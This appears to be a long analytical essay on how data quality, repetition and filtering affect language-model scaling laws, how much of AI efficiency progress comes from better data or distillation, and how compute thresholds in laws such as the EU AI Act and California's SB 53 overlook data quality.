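The filtered text is the better choice only if each of its tokens is worth more than 19.7/11.9, or 1.65, unfiltered tokens. The table shows the same calculation for a shorter and a longer run.

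| Training tokens | Effective data, filtered | Effective data, unfiltered | Break-even worth of a filtered token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 1.00 |
| 20 trillion | 11.9 trillion | 19.7 trillion | 1.65 |
| 100 trillion | 16.4 trillion | 78.1 trillion | 4.8 |

At 1 trillion training tokens, neither the filtered nor the unfiltered text needs to be repeated, so any improvement in quality makes the filter worthwhile. At 100 trillion, further repetition of the filtered text adds almost nothing, so the filter is worthwhile only if it makes tokens almost five times as valuable.

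A fixed quality constant could still be consistent with this result, because the best filter can change with the budget while Q stays the same. If the filtered text has a Q of 1, the break-even Q of the unfiltered pool under the fitted Q law is about 0.61 for the 20-trillion-token run and 0.21 for the 100-trillion-token run. A pool with a constant Q of 0.4 would therefore need filtering for the shorter run but not for the longer one.

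The numbers in the example are less certain than the direction of the effect, because R* depends on the rest of the formula. The value of 15.4 comes from a version that also discounts the parameters of models that are too large for their data. When Muennighoff and colleagues discounted only repeated data, R* fell to 2.9 and the fit was slightly worse. With 2.9, the break-even values for the longer runs would be 4.7 and 9.7. In both versions, extra repetition can become worthless but never harmful. But some of their models got worse when trained for too many epochs, and the fit excludes the ones they could identify. A hundred passes over 1 trillion tokens might well make a model worse too.

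### When a filter stops paying

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, showed that a filter can lose its advantage as training continues. They trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, using a pool of 128 million captioned images. A popular filter kept the tenth of the pool whose captions best matched their images. After training on 128 million samples, models using the filtered pool were 7.5 percentage points more accurate, on average across 18 tasks, than models using the full pool. Beyond about 450 million samples, when the model had seen each filtered image more than 30 times, the full pool gave better results.

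Their law gives each tier of data an exponent and a half-life:

error = d + a × nᵘ, where u halves in size after every τ repetitions

Here n is the number of samples seen, d is the error that would remain after endless training, and a is a scaling constant. The exponent u was −0.18 for the best tenth of the pool and −0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. While the images are new, doubling the number of samples removes about 12 per cent of the error above d with the best tenth and about 7 per cent with the fourth-best. After the fourth epoch, training on the best images again helped less than training on the worse ones for the first time.

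The Q law multiplies the number of tokens by a quality term, so a good token is always worth the same number of bad ones. In this law, quality changes the exponent instead, so that number shifts as training goes on. This is why Goyal and colleagues argue that effective data alone cannot describe a mixture of quality tiers.

Their figures don't transfer directly to text. CLIP learns by comparing each image with the captions of other images, so a pool twice as large offers four times as many comparisons. Developers routinely train these models for 30 to 40 epochs, far more than is usual for language models. Goyal and colleagues also could not tell whether a tier's exponent would stay the same in a pool a hundred times larger.

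### Training without a filter

In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), Leo Gao found early evidence of a similar problem in text. Aggressive filtering could make a GPT-like model worse on a wide range of tasks. Gao suspected that strict filtering exploits flaws in the score used to filter.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), a Stanford team, conclude in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that with enough compute, "the best data filter is no data filter". They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from the 240-trillion-token pool behind *DataComp-LM* and trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on them. For the smallest sample, they compared the raw text with five filtered versions. The mildest filter required text to contain a few common English words, such as "the" and "of", and kept 50.4 per cent of the tokens. The strictest,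 the full DCLM-Baseline procedure, kept 2.1 per cent.

Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually reached a lower loss when trained on the raw text than on any of the five filtered versions. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, still reached a lower loss with most of the filtered versions after 100 billion training tokens. Loss was averaged over C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic textbooks, which are much cleaner than the raw text.

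Mohri and colleagues then added two kinds of junk to the smallest sample. Documents made of random strings of letters did little harm to larger models, and other web pages with their words shuffled helped. After about 11 billion training tokens, a 330-million-parameter model did better with shuffled pages than without them, except when there were eight times as many shuffled tokens as normal ones. A shuffled page about Paris still has "France" and "Paris" close together, so a model could learn something from it. The extra pages could also keep the model from memorising the normal ones, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

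Heavy repetition probably explains much of the result on filters too. The strictest filter left only 14 million tokens of the smallest sample, so a run of 10 billion tokens would repeat them about 700 times, which no developer would do. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with larger samples, using the RefinedWeb filter, which keeps 13 per cent. The table shows when a model with 1 billion parameters began to do better trained on the raw text than on the filtered text.

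| Size of raw sample | Epochs of raw text at the crossover | Times the model would have read the filtered text |
|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | about 1 | about 8 |
| 2 billion tokens | about 3 | about 23 |
| 10 billion tokens | about 10 | about 77 |

Raw text therefore overtakes filtered text later as the supply grows. The crossover moved from 1 epoch to 10. It would have stayed at the same number of epochs for every sample if a filtered token were always worth the same number of raw ones and repeated data lost value at a fixed rate, so the size of the model relative to the data must also matter.

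Two methods of extrapolation put the crossover for the full 240 trillion tokens near 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Mohri and colleagues take as the best estimate for the largest current pretraining runs, although they cite a forecast of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. One method assumes four epochs, which by C ≈ 6ND implies a model with about 170 trillion parameters, over 400 times as many as the largest Llama 3 model. The other assumes 600 tokens per parameter, which implies about 17 trillion parameters and about 40 epochs. Both are far outside the range of the experiments.

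The study has other limits. It covers only pretraining of models that use all their parameters for every token, without synthetic data or changes to the data mix during training. Small samples also contain fewer duplicates than the full crawl. The result doesn't extend to text that is false but looks reliable. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would learn the wrong capital. They argue that such text is rare, citing a small search on four exam subjects in which pages supporting the right answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by more than ten to one.

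They also accept that filtering still matters when compute is scarce, as it is for every developer today. They report that *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, by Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, found that repeating high-quality text at low compute can work better than using a larger, loosely filtered set. The two studies are compatible because that paper describes current compute budgets and theirs describes a distant limit.

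### What determines the cost of repetition

Two studies from 2026 measure how the cost of repetition depends on the model. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, keep the basic law, count repeated tokens as if they were new, and add a penalty for overfitting, which is the tendency to memorise training text at the expense of predicting new text:

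penalty = P × R × N/U

P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token, so loss can rise when a large model trains too many times on too little text. This formula fitted the published results of Muennighoff and colleagues better than their own formula did.

The new law also led to a better choice of model size and number of epochs. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the 2023 law predicts that 950 million parameters and 7 epochs are best, while a more detailed version of the new law predicts 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the second reached a lower perplexity, 17.73 compared with 19.34. They also found that P depends on training settings as well as the data. Strong weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling parameters towards zero, reduced P by about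 70 per cent.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs directly with runs on new text, using models of up to 2 billion parameters. A token in the second epoch was worth 87 to 102 per cent of a new one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones, on average, after roughly this many epochs:

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

This point falls at about five epochs with 20 training tokens per parameter and about ten with 300. The effective-data formula with R* = 15.4 puts it at about 25 epochs. Part of the difference is because the 2023 law attributes some of the harm from repetition to surplus parameters. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text, which an effective-data formula cannot represent.

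Whether larger models tolerate less repetition depends on how much text they are trained on. With 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of web text grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed near 4 at every size.

The effect of repeating data also depends on the type of text and the order of the repetitions. After 16 epochs on computer code, a model's loss was well above its lowest point, but after 16 epochs on books it had not risen. Training on each portion of the data several times in a row was far worse than returning to it once per epoch, even though the number of repetitions was the same. Chai and Xiong's models were small and trained without weight decay, so the exact numbers may not apply to a frontier run.

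### A constant or a relation

The best case for a stable quality constant comes from ByteDance. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, ranked 3.7 trillion tokens of web text by the average of two classifier scores and divided them into six tiers. Their law gives each tier an information density f, and adds up what a model learns from all of them:

information = sum over tiers of f × M × log K × (1 − e^(−λR/log K))

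M is the number of different tokens from the tier, R is the number of times the model trains on them, K is the total number of training tokens, and λ depends on model size. Loss falls as a power of the total information.

Liu and colleagues fitted the law to 27 runs with models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The fitted law predicted the loss for new mixtures and for models of up to 7 billion parameters trained on up to 425 billion tokens, with an average error of 0.15 per cent and a largest error of 0.96 per cent. They also used it to choose a mixture for a 2.5-billion-parameter model, with half the tokens from the top 5 per cent of the text and nearly all the rest from the next 15 per cent. This mixture beat the four others they tried.

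So a fixed number per tier can work on real web text if the harm from repetition depends on the model and the budget. That dependence also explains how the same filter can help a small model and hurt a large one even when the text's density stays the same. The Q law can't produce this reversal because it puts model size and data in separate terms, so changing N never changes which of two datasets has the lower predicted loss for a given number of training tokens.

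The densities still reflect ByteDance's set-up more than the text itself. Two classifiers define the tiers, and the fitting procedure requires higher tiers to have higher densities, so the fit can't reveal whether the classifiers ranked the text wrongly. The study measures loss as perplexity on five standard tests, including MMLU and ARC. Other classifiers or tests could give different densities.

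On balance, the evidence suggests that a dataset's quality depends on the model, the budget and the test, rather than being a single constant. Within one developer's set-up, part of that relationship may be stable enough to plan a training run, which is what Liu and colleagues needed. To compare two developers' datasets this way, someone would again need access to the data, to sort both datasets with the same classifiers and fit one scaling law to models trained on each.

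## How much of AI's rising efficiency comes from better data

Outsiders without that access can still compare finished models. Each year developers need less training compute to reach a given level of ability. Researchers estimate this decline, which they usually call algorithmic progress, from published test results. Despite the name, most of their estimates include the effect of better data as well as better model designs and training methods.

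They include it because nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly. Researchers take the total gain in ability, work out how much of it extra compute explains, and attribute the remainder to progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens this to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. In its simplest form:

ability = A × T

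In the equation ability = A × T, T is training compute and A is whatever number makes the two sides equal. If an index of ability rises twelvefold while compute rises fourfold, A has tripled. Either a better model design or better training text could have caused the increase.

### Estimates from past models

Much of the later debate starts from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used published results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and an older collection called the Penn Treebank. In their version of the basic scaling law, parameters and tokens gain value over time:

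N′ = N × e^(pt) and D′ = D × e^(qt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and p and q are rates fitted to the results. If q were 0.7, a training token would be worth two tokens from the year before.

The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extending this trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, although no two models in the collection differed by that much. Physical training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period.

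D′ grows both when newer models learn more from each token and when the tokens are better. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate these two effects.

Their estimate ends in 2023 and covers only pretraining. To include later models, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with test scores. Tests become too easy within a few years, so few old and new models have taken the same ones. The December 2025 study links 179 models through 38 overlapping tests by giving each model a capability and each test a difficulty:

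expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent, and s controls how quickly scores rise around that point. A further formula relates capability to compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The researchers estimated k, the benefit of extra compute, within three families of Llama models, because the models in each family share algorithms and data. The remainder, b, rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. With an average k of 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The factor is 4 using Llama 2 alone and 20 using Llama 3.1 alone, and the overall range is 1 to 50. A new model family can bring new data as well as new algorithms, so b includes the effects of both.

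Epoch AI's 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists estimates of yearly efficiency gains whose error ranges together run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Comparing only two models can give an absurd rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute, which would compound to a 244-million-fold gain (5¹²) over a year. The essay's best guess, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold.

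If efficiency rose tenfold a year, it would have grown about a million-fold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were released almost six years apart. The two models' designs don't seem different enough to explain that. The essay suggests that most of the gain came from better data, and that some design changes improve efficiency more at larger scale.

### Experiments on data and design

Past results can't show how much each explanation contributes, because newer models differ from older ones in many ways at once. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) therefore trained small models with and without particular design improvements. They measured gains over an LSTM, the type of language model that transformers replaced. Multiplying the gains from the separate improvements gave a 21.7-fold gain, but a model with all of them had only a 7.9-fold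 gain.

Two changes were worth more at larger scale: the switch to transformers, and the better balance between parameters and tokens that Hoffmann and colleagues introduced. For 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which represents the compute of notable models in 2023, the estimated gains are:

352 (transformers) × 3.7 (better balance) × 2.6 (other changes) ≈ 3,400

Gundlach and colleagues put the total efficiency gain at a factor of 3,360. The 2024 estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times as large, but their work doesn't show that data explains the difference. They tested no datasets, and they list data selection as only one possible cause, alongside tokenizers, innovations they left out, and errors in their extrapolation. Those errors could be large, because the extrapolation reaches more than 100,000 times the compute of their LSTM runs. Using other studies, they estimated the gain from better datasets at a factor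 of 3 or less, but considered this too uncertain to include in the total.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined seven public training recipes with seven public datasets from 2019 to 2025 and scored the resulting models on ten tests, mostly multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from the 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, to the 2025 one, UltraFineWeb, gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0×, while moving from GPT-2's recipe to OLMo 2's gave 3.7×. The yearly gains were 1.51× for data and 1.24× for recipes, with standard errors of about 0.05 or 0.06. They expect the real uncertainty about recipes to be larger because they did only limited tuning of the training settings.

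This is the most direct evidence that data contributed more than design, but the runs used less than a millionth of the compute used to train the largest Llama 3 model. Patel and Han expect careful selection of text to matter less for large models, which is consistent with what Mohri and colleagues found about filters. Patel and Han also argue that many design changes were valuable because they made very large runs possible, a benefit that can't be seen in small runs. Both points suggest that data plays a smaller role in frontier models than in these runs.

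The estimate for data could also be too low because the experiment left out synthetic data and text commissioned from experts. It mainly measures better selection from the public web. The results also depend on the choice of tests. The Pile, a dataset that includes research papers, code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests cover everyday English.

### Dividing the credit

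When Patel and Han changed the dataset and recipe together, efficiency rose by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. The separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 multiply to 44, so they overlap. The table shows what this means for a developer moving from 2019 to 2025 methods, assuming that both separate gains start from the 2019 dataset and recipe.

| | 2019 data | 2025 data |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 design | 1 | 12.0 |
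| 2025 design | 3.7 | 15 |

Changing the data first improves efficiency by a factor of 12.0, and then changing the design improves it by another 1.25. In the reverse order, the new design gives a factor of 3.7 and the data another 4.1. Both orders start and end with the same models, but on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, data accounts for 92 per cent of the total gain if it comes first and 52 per cent if it comes last.

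Averaging over the two orders in which the new data and the new design can be added gives data 72 per cent of the credit. Data Shapley applies the same rule to documents, and the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues used it to divide credit between compute and algorithms. The average is a reasonable way to share credit, but a developer who already has the new design should expect a gain of 4.1 from the new data.

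Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent. In their grid, a fixed effect for each dataset plus one for each recipe explained 88 per cent of the variation in test scores. But that result concerns scores at a single budget. Scores don't rise evenly with compute, so two gains can add up in points and still overlap when converted into compute.

Filling in such a table for a commercial model would require one training run with the old data and new design, another with the new data and old design, and access to both datasets. Developers have little reason to publish any of this. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) instead analyzes models from outside the companies, dividing the differences between them into the effects of compute, progress shared across the industry, the company and the individual model. In mathematics, the individual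 effect for a model at the 90th percentile was equivalent to 186 times as much compute as for one at the 10th. The paper suggests that some developers may have targeted mathematics, but its method can't show whether they did so with better training text, more practice in post-training or both.

Some advances don't divide neatly into data and method. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues from experience in the field that better data had far more impact than most recent changes in method. His main exceptions are reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. Both depend heavily on their datasets. Reinforcement learning can't improve a model's mathematics without suitable problems, which could be counted as data or as part of the method.

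Even a careful comparison of model designs can mislead if the models are trained on different data. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites runs by NVIDIA in which 8-billion-parameter models trained on 1 trillion tokens averaged 60.1 on ten tests with Nemotron-CC's high-quality text, 57.0 with DCLM and 53.2 with FineWeb-Edu. This spread of about 7 points is larger than the gain from the new design the paper studies. If someone trained the old design on FineWeb-Edu and the new one on Nemotron-CC, most of the apparent improvement would come from the data.

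### Training data made by models

Part of Nemotron-CC's advantage probably comes from synthetic data, which is training text that a model has written or rewritten. A developer takes web pages, asks a model to restate their contents in other forms, discards poor results and trains on the rest. A page that mentions a chemist's birth year once might become a short biography, a quiz question and an entry in a timeline. According to *Physics of Language Models*, models in earlier experiments could recall a fact when needed if their training text had expressed it in varied ways.

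Distillation uses the outputs of a stronger model, the teacher, to train another model, the student. The usual procedure when a developer can only query the teacher is:

1. The developer collects questions or tasks in the area where the student should improve.
2. The teacher answers them, often writing out its reasoning.
3. The developer removes answers that are wrong, badly formatted or too easy to be useful.
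4. The student trains on the remaining questions and answers by predicting the next token, so the teacher's wording becomes more probable.

A developer with full access to the teacher model can also train the student model to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the chosen token alone.

Two studies from early 2025 found that very few examples can be enough to fine-tune a model. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (*s1*, 2025) collected 59,029 questions and had a Google Gemini model write reasoning and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen models could already solve. They chose 1,000 of the remaining 24,496, covering 50 subjects and favouring long reasoning. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a finished 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on this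 set for 26 minutes using 16 H100 chips.

The table gives results on the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition.

| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Qwen before the extra training | 8 |
| After training on 1,000 examples | 15 |
| The same, when made to reason for longer | 17 |
| Gemini, the teacher | 18 |

Models trained on 1,000 examples picked at random, or only for length or variety, scored around 30 per cent lower on average than the model trained on the chosen set, while training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain over it. Yet a language model that graded the chosen answers judged only 53.6 per cent of them correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student model to learn the process of reasoning. A measure of quality based on freedom from error would therefore rate this dataset poorly, even though it was very effective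 for training.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, trained a model on 817 examples. It scored 57.1 per cent on the same type of competition and 94.8 per cent on MATH, another set of competition problems. Earlier models trained on about a hundred times as many examples had scored 6.5 and 59.2 per cent. The researchers argue that a few good examples can show a model how to use mathematical knowledge it gained in pretraining. They point out that Llama 3 was trained on 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning alone, about twice the 1.8 trillion they give for all of Llama 2's training. On this account, the same 817 examples would improve a model much less if its pretraining had included little mathematics.

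Strong models also helped choose the examples. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems, removed those that a Qwen mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, and kept only those that reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 often got wrong. So neither result means that 1,000 examples are enough to train a reasoning model from scratch.

### Compute spent elsewhere

The *s1* training run took 6.9 chip-hours, or roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP at the speed of the largest DataComp-LM runs. Pretraining a model with 32 billion parameters on only 20 tokens per parameter would take about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about 12,000 times as much. An estimate of the compute behind *s1*'s mathematical ability that counted only the 26-minute training run would therefore leave out nearly all of it. Adding Qwen's pretraining would still leave out the compute used to train Gemini and generate its answers.

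Suppose a teacher model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, generates 1 trillion tokens of text for a student model with 8 billion parameters. Generating each token takes about two operations per teacher parameter, because generation doesn't update the teacher's parameters.

| Stage | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Generating the text | 8.0 × 10²³ |
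| Training the student | 4.8 × 10²² |

Generating the text took about 17 times as much compute as training the student on it, and the student's training run is about 0.13 per cent of the total when the teacher's training is included. Counting all of the teacher's training compute towards the student would be too harsh if the teacher is also used to serve customers or train other students, but there is no natural rule for dividing that compute among these uses.

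Leaving out the teacher's compute makes progress look faster. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. If only the student's compute is counted, it appears to use compute more than thirty times as efficiently, although nobody could have trained it this way without the teacher. For this reason, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves out distilled models, but researchers can exclude only the ones they know about. Distillation may also have a large effect on the cost of using models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) attributes most of the fall in that cost to distillation from frontier models into small ones.

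Distillation can give a smaller model much of the best existing model's ability, but someone has to train that larger model first. Epoch AI points out that distillation doesn't let a developer exceed the best model's ability with the compute that model used.

### The dispute over Chinese models

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese developers of distilling American models. The developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, often through intermediaries that hide where requests come from. They call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development.

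They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. A student model's training cost does leave out its teacher's. But the $5.6 million figure comes from the technical report on DeepSeek-V3, which the company first released in December 2024, and most of the American models the advisory lists as sources for V3 and R1 came out later. Those models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could have contributed only to later versions of V3 and R1.

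The number of tokens alone doesn't show how much distillation helped. Ten billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of the text used to train the largest Llama 3 model, but *s1* more than doubled a model's competition score with only a thousand examples. The effect depends on what the examples contain and how capable the student model already is.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, 2026). Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to train a Qwen model. They warned that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies'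 breakthroughs.

Distillation is common worldwide and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. At talks in July 2026, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

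All three spoke anonymously, and Reuters' documents show that developers use distillation but not how much it has narrowed the gap. A developer could test this by training the same model with and without the distilled data, but the result could depend on the order in which the developer made its improvements. If *LIMO*'s explanation is right, answers from American models help a Chinese model more when it already has good pretraining, so the improvement would depend on both the answers and the pretraining.

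## Compute thresholds in law and what they assume about data

Most laws on advanced AI set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer has extra duties. But better text and distilled answers can make a model more capable without adding to the compute of its own training run.

### The thresholds

California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, as the think tank AEI reports in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and so has the European Union. The table draws mainly on the comparison in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026).

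| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Enacted | The developer can contest the classification |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Enacted | The heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Enacted, amended March 2026 | Uses California's language |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Enacted | Matches California |
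| Great American AI Act | 10²⁶ | Draft in the US House | Matches California |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Rescinded January 2025 | Developers had to report to the federal government |

Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm. Its developer must notify the European Commission, but can try to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria that include the quality or size of its dataset.

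SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill places two levels of duty on developers of these models. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a transparency report for each model they release and a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Those that meet only the compute threshold must publish a shorter report. The bill prescribes no safety standard at either level.

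The figure of 10²⁶ comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. No model on the market had used that much compute at the time. The first was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, a month after President Trump rescinded the order. The order also set a lower threshold, a thousandth of the general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It is the only threshold in the table that depends on the training data, and it depends on the data's subject rather than its quality.

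Training the example model, with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold and below all the American ones. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP, its developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens, regardless of their quality.

### What goes into the total

A threshold also needs a rule for what compute to count. The definitions in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. They don't mention the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic data. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, an explanatory passage that guides how officials read the law, lists synthetic data generation alongside pretraining and fine-tuning.

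The difference can be large when, as in the earlier example, a teacher model with 400 billion parameters generates 1 trillion tokens of text and a student model with 8 billion parameters trains on them.

| What the count includes | Student's total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| The student's training | 4.8 × 10²² |
| The student's training and the writing of the text | 8.5 × 10²³ |
| Both of these and the teacher's training | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |

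Counting the compute the teacher used to generate the text makes the student's total almost 18 times as large, but that is still only about a twelfth of the EU threshold. The teacher would have to generate more than 12 trillion tokens for generation alone to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. This student would exceed the threshold only if the teacher's own training were also counted, and the recital doesn't mention that training.

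New York's RAISE Act originally went further than California's law by covering models distilled from frontier models. It also required a frontier model's compute to have cost at least $100 million. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the amendments of March 2026 removed both provisions in favour of California's wording. The distillation rule had its own minimum cost, which the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* puts at $5 million. Even before the amendments, the rule would therefore have missed small projects such as *s1*, which took 7 chip-hours of training.

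### The argument for compute

The case for compute thresholds has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer can know a model's training compute early, before training begins.
2. More compute brings more ability when other factors are similar.
3. More capable models can do more harm.
4. Compute is therefore a usable first filter for finding models that need scrutiny.

The premise about timing is the strongest, because a developer has to choose the number of parameters and tokens and reserve the chips before a large run, so it can calculate C ≈ 6ND in advance. The total can still grow, because later reinforcement learning also counts. Outsiders can check some of this from records of chip use, though current laws do little to help them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act put duties only on model developers, while SB 1047, an earlier California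 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would also have put duties on the companies that supply the compute.

The link between ability and harm is looser and depends on a model's safeguards, who can use it and what it is good at. Experts wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) for the state before SB 53 passed. *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, summarises the report's position that fixed thresholds are both too narrow and too broad, since a small model that helps design malware deserves scrutiny and a large one that only analyses business data may not. The legislature conceded a similar point in SB 53, whose text, as given in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic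 risk in future.

Data quality matters to the remaining premise, that more compute brings more ability when other factors are similar. Training text is one of those factors, and outsiders cannot tell whether two companies' text is similar. Legislators could correct for some differences between models. For example, a developer that trains a small model on far more tokens than is compute-efficient gets less ability from its compute, and a scaling law can estimate how much less because parameters and tokens can both be counted. Legislators cannot make a similar correction for data quality because it has no agreed unit.

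The premise that more compute produces a more capable model still holds over a wide enough range. A model trained with 10²² FLOP on excellent text won't match one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP on ordinary text, because no measured gain from better data comes close to that of 10,000 times more compute. The premise is unreliable only for models within a few multiples of the threshold, but those are the models the threshold is meant to separate.

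Take the example model again. Suppose its developer replaces the training text with the same number of better tokens, and the improvement has a compute-equivalent gain of 3:

3 × 3.6 × 10²⁵ = 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The model now performs like one trained with about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the older text. Its training compute, as counted by law, is still 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so SB 53 does not cover it, though it would cover an equally capable model trained on the older text. Both models exceed the EU threshold, so the change makes no difference there.

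The factor of 3 in this illustration is an assumption, but it is within the range that researchers have measured in small runs. On its target tests, Apple's selection of web pages gained a factor of about 2 over DCLM-Baseline and 4.7 over unfiltered text. Such gains vary with the tests and probably shrink in larger runs.

### Claude models below 10²⁶

Some frontier models have since fallen below the American threshold. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who works on the safety of its scaling, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI ability, and some were well below the threshold.

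"Most" allows for some models above the threshold, and the statement gives an upper limit rather than a figure for each model. It is still strong evidence against treating 10²⁶ as the point where frontier ability begins. The statement also runs partly against Anthropic's interest. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information has a competitive downside, and he expects a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes its training is more efficient. That comparison is a guess, since he can't see other developers' figures.

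McCandlish credits algorithms for much of the recent improvement. The statement doesn't separate better training text from better model designs or training methods, so it can't be used to measure data quality.

Published rates of progress give a rough idea of how much each cause could contribute. The table shows how much compute would be needed in late 2026, at those rates, to match the ability of a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2023, when the threshold first appeared.

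| What improves | Gain per year | Gain over three years | Compute needed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training recipes (Patel and Han) | 1.24 | 1.9 | 5.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Datasets (Patel and Han) | 1.51 | 3.4 | 2.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Both together (Patel and Han) | 1.57 | 3.9 | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| All of pretraining (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues) | 2.8 | 23 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
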